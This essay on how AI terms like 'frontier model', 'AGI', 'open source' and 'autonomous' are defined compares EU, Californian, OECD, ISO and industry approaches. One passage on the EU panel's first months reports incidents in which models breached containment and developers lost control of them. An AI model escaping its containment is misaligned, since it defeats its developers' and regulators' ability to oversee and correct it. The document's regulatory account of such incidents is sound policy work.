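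The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers to demand information, test the model or require changes. It isn't required to use them. Recital 163 of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, goes further than the binding articles by describing alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations.

The regulation does not require the office to give reasons when it closes an alert without acting, although the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents. The two-week period begins only when the alert is complete, and the office can suspend that period by asking for more information. A decision to investigate does not settle whether the model has systemic risk, because designation follows a separate procedure.

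The panel also depends on the office for evidence. Officials appoint a panel member as rapporteur, or lead author, for a task. The rapporteur can request a developer's documents if a third of the panel agrees. If the office consents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read them. An alert based on those documents could therefore need the votes of 28 members who had not seen them.

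Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects that the office has overlooked a model has to build the case without pay. The Commission could improve this cheaply by paying members for a fixed number of days to use as they choose.

### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before August 2026, when it would gain full powers to investigate developers. Applications closed in September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve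 months.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and was still working out the scope of its initial projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. Six months is too short to judge the panel's accuracy, but the late start shows that a panel can be slow to set up even when the regulator wants it quickly.

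### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a private contract to let a panel settle their dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can. The companies' 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

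A later agreement defined AGI by profit instead. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a 2024 report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a popular product could meet this definition without being generally intelligent.

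In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, until AGI. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel found. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, which was a good reason to let neither decide alone.

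The announcement did not name the members or specify who would choose them, what test they would apply, or how long they would have. The 2019 definition would not have settled a close case. Suppose an AI system outperformed people in jobs that account for 55% of wages but only 40% of working hours. It would outperform people at "most" work measured by wages, but not by hours. By choosing between these measures, the panel would have written part of the definition, although its official role was only to apply it.

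In a joint statement posted by Microsoft in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. It is less clear what happened to the rights over research methods, which the announcement doesn't mention either.

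The panel thus lost most or all of its purpose after six months, without any known ruling. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" before the companies created the panel, according to The Decoder. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies eventually chose a date and a cap over an expert judgment. A legislature can't always do the same, since a safety duty has to apply to the right models, but it can use a date instead of a disputed term when a date would work.

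### California's advisers and verifiers

California has given experts two roles, neither of which includes authority over a definition. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the November 2026 report behind Governor Newsom's recommendations, with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names them as Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. Hadfield, Nelson and Reich are academics who study how law and society deal with technology, and Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter.

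None of the four is known mainly for training AI models, but that suits the questions they faced. The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, require independent testing through training and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down. These are largely choices about who should bear risk and who should have power. The experts could advise on the wording of a new law, but only the legislature can enact it.

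SB 813, which Newsom signed shortly before the report, gives experts a more practical role. It creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors who check compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, both laws are about testing, and neither includes a power to give an authoritative interpretation of "frontier model" or any other term.

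An auditor still has to interpret the definition to apply it. Suppose a developer's total is 9 × 10^25 operations, or 1.1 × 10^26 if it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 does not clearly settle which total is right, but an auditor checking compliance must pick one. That choice is not binding, because the Attorney General enforces the act and may disagree, and a court would make the final decision.

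However, if few disputes reach a court, the auditors' usual method of counting compute will become the working definition. Where developers choose and pay their own auditors, auditors who count less compute may get more business. The state could prevent this by publishing its own counting rules before the first audits.

### A court for scientific facts

Legislators turn to panels partly because experts seem able to settle the facts and leave value judgments to politicians. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed an institution based on this division in "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment", a 1967 article in *Science*. In 1976, a presidential task force he led worked out a procedure for a "science court".

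Each side of a technical dispute would have a case manager, who would list the factual claims that side relied on. The managers would first try to agree on as many claims as they could, then argue the rest before a few judges, using evidence and cross-examination. The judges would be skilled scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish what they believed to be true and how sure they were, but would not recommend a policy.

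No government adopted the science court as a permanent institution. Minnesota's governor proposed one in 1977 to settle a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland. The farmers wanted to argue about both the line's health effects and whether the state needed it, and the court never sat. It might have answered the health question well, but much of the dispute would have remained unresolved.

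Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science, argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that the scientific committees that advise American agencies cannot keep to pure science. She distinguished ordinary research from "regulatory science", which agencies use to make decisions. Researchers with weak data can wait for better data, but agencies often have deadlines, so their advisers must choose how to fill the gaps, for example by deciding how far a result in mice applies to people. Such choices depend partly on whether it seems worse to raise a false alarm or to miss a real danger.

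Jasanoff also found that agencies and their critics fight over which questions to call "science", because the label determines who gets to answer them. In her account, expert committees do best when advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy as they go, rather than assuming it has already been drawn.

### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is a good test of both positions. Two expert bodies assessed it in 2015 and reached conclusions that seemed to contradict each other. They were the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on whether to approve pesticides.

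| | IARC, March 2015 | EFSA, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What it assessed | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Glyphosate alone |
| Studies it used | Publicly available ones | Those and unpublished company studies |
| Evidence of cancer in people | "Limited" | "Very limited" |
| Evidence of cancer in animals | "Sufficient" | Not enough to classify it as a carcinogen |
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard |

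Part of the conflict arose because IARC and EFSA were answering different questions. Weedkillers contain other chemicals that may be harmful, so a product could be dangerous even if its main ingredient were not. Both bodies reached conclusions about hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all. The conflict therefore has less to do than it seems with the distinction commentators often draw, that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk at the doses people actually encounter.

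The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal data differently. In a 1983 study, researchers fed glyphosate to male mice and initially reported kidney tumours in none of the 49 undosed mice, none of 49 on a low dose, one of 50 on a middle dose and three of 50 on the highest. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between the highest-dose and undosed groups about 12% of the time. The figure is about 2% for a trend test, which uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. By convention, scientists take a result seriously if the figure is below 5%, so whether this result meets the threshold depends on the test. Pathologists who later re-examined the tissue reported a tumour in one undosed mouse, which raises the trend figure to about 6.5%.

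IARC gave more weight to trends of this kind across several studies. EFSA gave more weight to comparisons between pairs of groups, to how often undosed mice in other experiments developed the same tumours, and to the fact that the increases appeared only at very high doses. Both approaches are defensible, and neither body had made an arithmetical mistake.

A science court would have helped with some of this. Its case managers would soon have noticed that one body was assessing products and the other an ingredient, and its judges could have ruled on the disputed tumour. But the judges could not have decided from science alone how strong the evidence must be before a government calls something a carcinogen. Jasanoff's argument holds for that part of the dispute but less well for the rest, which clearer questions would have removed. Panels could follow Kantrowitz's procedure without his promise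 of pure fact if they listed their assumptions and explained how different ones would change the answer.

California then listed glyphosate in 2017 under Proposition 65, a state law that requires it to list substances that IARC has classified in certain ways. Sellers would have had to warn buyers that glyphosate was known to the state to cause cancer. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the state could not require this warning, partly because most other regulators disagreed with IARC. California had in effect let a foreign panel decide which substances to list, without asking it whether buyers needed a warning.

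A law that refers AI disputes to an expert panel could lead to findings that appear to conflict. The EU doesn't count a developer's safeguards when it classifies a model, while a Californian verifier might test the finished product with its safeguards in place. The EU panel could then warn that a model has systemic risk while the verifier passes a product built on it, and both could be right. Legislators can limit such confusion by specifying whether the panel should judge the model or the product, and whether it may rely on confidential tests that outsiders can't check.

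### A small pool of experts

Ties to interested parties damaged trust on both sides of the glyphosate dispute. An adviser to IARC's group later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, the maker of the best-known glyphosate weedkiller. Emails released in court showed Monsanto staff discussing how to ghostwrite scientific papers. AI panels face a harder version of this problem because fewer people have the relevant skills, and those people change jobs often.

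Ziosi and 17 others wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53. Its notes show that six of the 18 had changed jobs by the time it came out. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball had joined OpenAI. Another had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Two had moved to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, and the sixth to another research institute. None of these moves is improper, but they mean that a state official and a company's adviser may have developed their interpretation of the act together.

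Some experts also serve on more than one body. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. He and at least five other members of the EU panel also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies. If these groups agree on what counts as a dangerous model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate sets of experts would be.

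A rule against working for developers does not cover every tie. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Members of the EU panel would have to declare such an interest if it might reasonably seem to affect their judgment, but it would not automatically disqualify them.

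Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for auditors that would also suit panels. They want experts to disclose financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They suggest urgently seeking ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that supervises the accountants who audit listed companies. This new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

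Cooling-off periods would close the main gap in the EU's rules, but they would make it harder to recruit experts from industry. If the EU required two years on each side of a two-year term, an expert would have to stay out of the industry for six years to serve once. Many of the people who know most about training large models would refuse, and a larger share of the panel would be academics who have never trained one.

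Kantrowitz's separation of judges from advocates offers a way to avoid this problem. Developers' staff and their critics could argue the technical case before the panel, while its voting members came from neighbouring fields such as statistics, computer security and exam design. Far more people are qualified to judge under this arrangement, and few of them are likely to want a job at an AI company. But they would need time to learn the subject, and the two weeks the AI Office has to deal with an alert would not be enough.

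## Standards bodies and agreement among practitioners

Standards bodies include people with a stake in the outcome, whom expert panels try to keep from voting. The theory is that a definition works better if the people who have to use it write it together. A legislature can give a standards body's definition legal force, or it can adopt wording that practitioners have agreed on without a formal committee.

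### How a committee agrees on a word

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies whose members are national standards institutes. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which sets out the field's basic vocabulary. The institutes nominate experts, whose employers usually pay for their time, and a working group of those experts writes a draft. The institutes comment on the draft and the group responds, repeating the process until the committee's leaders judge that the text has consensus. ISO defines consensus as the point when no important interest still opposes the text on a substantial point, even if agreement is not unanimous.

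The institutes then vote, and a standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating institutes vote, with 21 in favour and nine against, the standard fails because 30% of the votes are against it. A minority can therefore block a definition, which pushes drafters towards wording that few institutes oppose. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this definition includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

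The standard uses other words more strictly than most people do. It calls a system autonomous only if the system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. A self-driving taxi that can't change either counts only as fully automated. Nevada's legislators plainly used "autonomous" in a looser sense.

SC 42 published the standard in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then had to start work on an amendment about generative AI.

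CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. According to CEN and CENELEC, the committee adopts international standards where they exist and writes others to support European law. It adopted ISO/IEC 22989 in 2023. JTC 21's own drafts go through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and normally a formal vote that gives larger countries more weight. If a standard passes, every member institute must publish it as a national standard.

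### How a private text gains legal force

Since 1985 the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, they write the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the company as complying with the matching part of the law. A company can comply in other ways, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough.

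Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work but can't vote or dictate technical content. The Commission can, however, refuse to cite a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one already cited.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their use of AI. The Commission considered whether following it could satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management and decided that it could not, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well, for instance by insuring itself against lawsuits, without making anybody safer.

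Harmonised standards mostly specify how to meet a legal duty, while the AI Act determines who has that duty. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewers, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. JTC 21 is preparing an overview of key terms, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the document as informative only, with no presumption of conformity.

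JTC 21 has even less influence over the term "general-purpose AI model". The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the act's timetable, says that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for such models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. Brundage and colleagues wrote that complying with the code gives developers a presumption of conformity, but according to the Parliament's note, only harmonised standards can do that.

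In the United States, a legislature or agency can make a private standard binding by citing it, which is called incorporation by reference. The regulation does not reproduce the standard's text, but federal law treats the text as published if the people affected can reasonably obtain it. A federal agency must cite a particular edition, and a later edition has no effect until the agency amends its rule. This stops a private body from changing the law by itself, but it freezes the definition. In the 2011 dispute over small electric motors, the judges had to use a manufacturers' standard from 1987 because Congress had written that edition into the statute. If Congress had cited ISO/IEC 22989 in 2022, an amendment on generative AI would not change the law until Congress acted again.

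### Three years for one standard

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, under which JTC 21 would hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

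By October 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have. The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and members approved the text in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) welcomed its publication with the words "This standard changes everything." The standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The remaining standards were still in development.

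Almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and that date. A quality management standard can still be useful after such a delay, but a compute threshold would have been more than 400 times too high on its first day, because training methods were improving sixfold a year.

The private committee's delay in writing standards for how to comply with the act also affected when the rules would apply. Partly because the standards were missing, the EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date to August 2028.

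The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards fail to appear or prove inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gap. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, which is about as long as ChatGPT has existed.

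### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated work on the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission said it did not have them. JTC 21's online platform shows which national institute appointed each expert, but not who employs them, and a code of conduct discourages participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

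The Commission cited a survey that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. In it, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the charge of dominance. But a head count does not show how many hours each expert can spend on drafting. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complaint also included a request that consultants name the clients they represent.

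The Commission's stronger reply is that turning a legal requirement into a technical test takes industry knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the result. Outsiders also had a real part in drafting EN 18286. An association of small businesses leads the working group, and the consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that its experts contributed from the beginning. The EU helps to pay for this work through operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. But those grants cover standards for every kind of product, and a large AI company could spend as much by assigning a handful of engineers to standards work.

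The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman nevertheless called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Even a balanced committee would face the objection that it decides questions of value as if they were technical. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and any remaining risk to be "acceptable". Under the Commission's checklist for reviewers, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices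 and should include reproducible tests. It's hard to see how a committee can write such a standard without interpreting the law, which the checklist discourages.

Suppose that, under a standard, a hiring tool passes if it wrongly rejects no more than 5% of qualified applicants. Anyone with the right data can run that test, but the committee has decided what share of qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject. If the standard instead requires each company to choose and document an acceptable rate, the company makes that decision. EN 18286 largely avoids this value choice because it concerns management processes, but the choice will be harder to avoid in standards on accuracy and bias. The Commission's review and the Parliament's right to object are useful checks if someone notices that the percentage reflects a value choice.

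### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their standards. The German institute DIN lists its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. A bank building a credit-scoring system can easily afford that, but the price may deter a customer who wants to know what the bank should have done.

Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. The Court had already held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It now concluded that people must be able to read them, and that this public interest outweighed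 the reasons for secrecy.

The ruling concerned the Commission's duty to disclose documents on request. It did not abolish copyright in standards or make the standards bodies give them away. The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026. The public can also comment on drafts during the enquiry, but minutes and experts' written contributions stay confidential. An outsider can therefore learn what the committee decided more easily than why it did so or whose argument prevailed.

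Public.Resource.Org won a related case in the United States in 2023. A federal appeals court held that its non-commercial posting online of standards incorporated into law was fair use. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the staff who run their committees. That is a fair point, but legislatures that rely on the standards could pay for them directly.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

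Governments can also agree on a definition among themselves and leave each country to adopt it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, defined "AI system" in 2019 with the help of outside experts and revised the wording in November 2023. The definition isn't binding, but several legislatures have copied it.

| | OECD, 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
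|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How it works | Not specified | Not specified | Infers from its input how to produce outputs | Infers from its input how to produce outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Forecasts, recommendations, decisions, content | Predictions, recommendations, decisions, content | Predictions, recommendations, decisions, content |
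| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | May adapt |

The revision added "content" because chatbots and image generators produce text and pictures rather than predictions in the ordinary sense. It dropped "human-defined" because a system that learns from examples can pick up aims that nobody wrote down.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The list included statistical methods, so critics feared that the act would cover a lot of ordinary software. Negotiators replaced the list with the OECD's approach. The OECD approved its revised definition on 8 November 2023, a month before negotiators reached a political deal on the act, and the act follows the new text closely. California's SB 53 uses similar wording, so a company can read the two laws together.

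Agreeing on the wording did not settle the hard cases, and most of the dispute is now about what "infers" means. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission excluded some programs that follow fixed rules, including chess programs that search through possible moves and score them with a preset formula. On that reading, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might not count as AI. The older wording is also still used in Europe, because JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 22989 before the OECD revised its definition. An engineer who uses the official European vocabulary is therefore using a different definition from the one in the act.

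### Three ways to be near the frontier

Practitioners agree much less about "frontier". Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found no single accepted definition. Some writers define it by capability relative to other models, some add a test of danger, some use the amount of compute, and some dismiss the term as hype.

Even the relative definitions differ. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, uses one to decide which companies can join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The developer can show this with ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum made the definition wider than the state of the art to bring in more companies.

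Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 accepted a narrower definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it trails the state of the art by a year or less across many general benchmarks.

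To see how far these definitions diverge, suppose there are six general-purpose models, each with a general score and a score for hacking ability.

| Model | Release | General score | Hacking score | Seoul: matches the best | Auditing paper: within a year | Forum: beats year-old models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 months ago, to everyone | 50 | 20 | No | No | No |
| Birch | 15 months ago, to everyone | 60 | 30 | No | No | Yes |
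| Cedar | 13 months ago, to a few partners | 75 | 45 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elm | 6 months ago, to everyone | 70 | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| Fir | 2 months ago, to everyone | 90 | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holly | 1 month ago, to everyone | 55 | 50 | No | No | Yes |

The Seoul wording covers one model, the auditing paper's covers two and the Forum's covers five. Elm fails the auditing paper's test because Cedar scored higher 13 months ago. It passes the Forum's test because Cedar was never widely deployed, so Elm only has to beat Birch. If "state of the art" meant only widely released models, Birch and Elm would also meet the auditing paper's definition. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic at first restricted the release of Mythos. A definition that counts unreleased models is also hard to apply, because a developer may not know how well a rival's unreleased model performs.

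Holly meets the Forum's definition only because it scores higher than Birch on hacking. Birch still meets the definition because the Forum compares it with other models of the same age, and Birch outperforms Ash.

If nobody beats Fir for the next ten months but five rivals equal it on every test, all six models would satisfy both the Seoul wording and the auditing paper's. The Forum's definition would cover Fir but none of the rivals, because they match a year-old model without outperforming it. If Fir could help somebody attack a power grid, the Forum's category would exclude the rivals just as that ability became common. This gap matters little in a membership rule but would be a serious fault in a statute.

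Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown in progress could leave very few systems within their definition. This suggests that the result depends on how many rivals catch up. They also concede that their focus on general ability misses specialised systems with dangerous skills, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Like a relative compute threshold, any of these definitions makes one company's duties depend on what its competitors do.

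### The dispute over open source AI

Software developers have had a widely accepted definition of "open source" since 1998, when a nonprofit called the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published one. Under this definition, anyone may use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. Applying it to AI is difficult because an AI model's behaviour depends on its weights and training data as well as its code.

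After a long public consultation, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released the first version of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet the definition, a developer must publish the model's weights and training code. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OSI accepted this compromise because some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be shared.

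The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free software, objected that OSI's definition of open source AI demanded too little, because nobody can properly study a model without its data. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, thought the definition demanded too much and said that no single definition of open source AI existed. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it prohibits some uses. OSI's testers found that neither Llama 2 nor Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral with a much more permissive licence, met the definition.

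The EU set its own criteria for open source in the AI Act, which exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a licence does not qualify if it has special terms for companies above a certain number of users, but it may include some narrow restrictions for safety.

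On this test, Llama's licence fails and Mixtral's would probably pass. The EU agrees with OSI about licences but requires less information about training. Every developer of a general-purpose model in the EU, exempt or not, must publish a summary of its training data, so legislators had less reason to make data disclosure a condition of the exemption.

The Open Source Initiative's authority had rested on developers' willingness to accept its judgment. That willingness was easier to sustain before the "open source" label brought a legal exemption and before one of the world's largest companies had built a brand on it. Practitioners can still give a legislature a well-tested draft, but somebody else has to be able to decide on the definition once money depends on it.

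### A capability definition from the US centre

A federal agency could combine practitioners' knowledge with public authority. In August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposed this for the term "frontier model" in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Under the proposal, Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests leading models, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

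Developers already do something similar in their own safety policies, where capability thresholds had become the most common kind of threshold by early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the invented example, a threshold of 50 on the hacking test would cover Fir and Holly. The Seoul and auditing definitions both miss Holly, whose general score is poor. If ten more models reached 50 next year, the threshold would cover them too, even if the best model had moved far ahead.

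Maldonado might not welcome that result. The proposal is meant to limit the category to a "relatively small number" of models, and it cites with approval the EU's comparison with the most advanced ones. But dangerous capabilities spread, and if 200 models can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a definition based on that risk has to cover all 200. Limiting it to the best 20 would leave out models that pose the same risk. Congress would have to choose between these aims before CAISI could write a test.

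Developers would not know a model's score before training it. CAISI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing sample tasks and a passing score, and by accepting developers' forecasts before a training run. As the Forum notes, a capability score also leaves out how people will use the model, so duties about deployment would need another criterion.

CAISI's lack of resources is a more immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI has substantially less. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. It would be easy for developers to capture an office that needs their cooperation to run its tests and is instructed to consult them about the passing score. Congress could require CAISI to consult academics and public-interest groups as well and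 to publish the advice it receives, and could give it a right of access to the models it must classify.

The definition would need legal force too. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are mostly voluntary. If Congress told companies to follow whatever CAISI published, a developer could challenge any update that had skipped the usual rulemaking. It would be safer for Congress to name the harms and the level of AI capability that should trigger duties, and for the Commerce Department to adopt CAISI's tests by rule, even though each update would then take months.

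## The word "autonomous"

Most definitions of "frontier model" are recent, but adjudicators have argued over "autonomous" for longer. Engineers, legislators, judges, soldiers and diplomats have each defined it for their own purposes, and their definitions differ even when they agree on what a machine can do.

### Six levels of driving automation

For cars, the most widely used definitions come from SAE International, a professional society for engineers in the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE issued the first edition in 2014.

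| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes |
| 3 | Conditional | Drives and watches the road, in certain conditions | Takes over when asked |
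| 4 | High | Drives in certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Full | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels count only automation that works "on a sustained basis". Emergency braking lasts only a moment, so a car with no other automation is at level 0. Nevada's first law on driverless cars had no such qualification, so it accidentally covered ordinary new cars.

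The most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes for an hour without a mistake, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the system watches the road, and the driver only has to respond to what Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* calls "a request to intervene". That handover is difficult. An international regulation on automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself, and at 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 300 metres in that time.

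SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but legislators borrowed them. Nevada now defines an autonomous vehicle as one designed to function at level 3, 4 or 5, and California's rules for testing such vehicles cover the same levels. SAE's standard advises against the word "autonomous" because some people use it only for level 5 and others use it for systems with much less automation.

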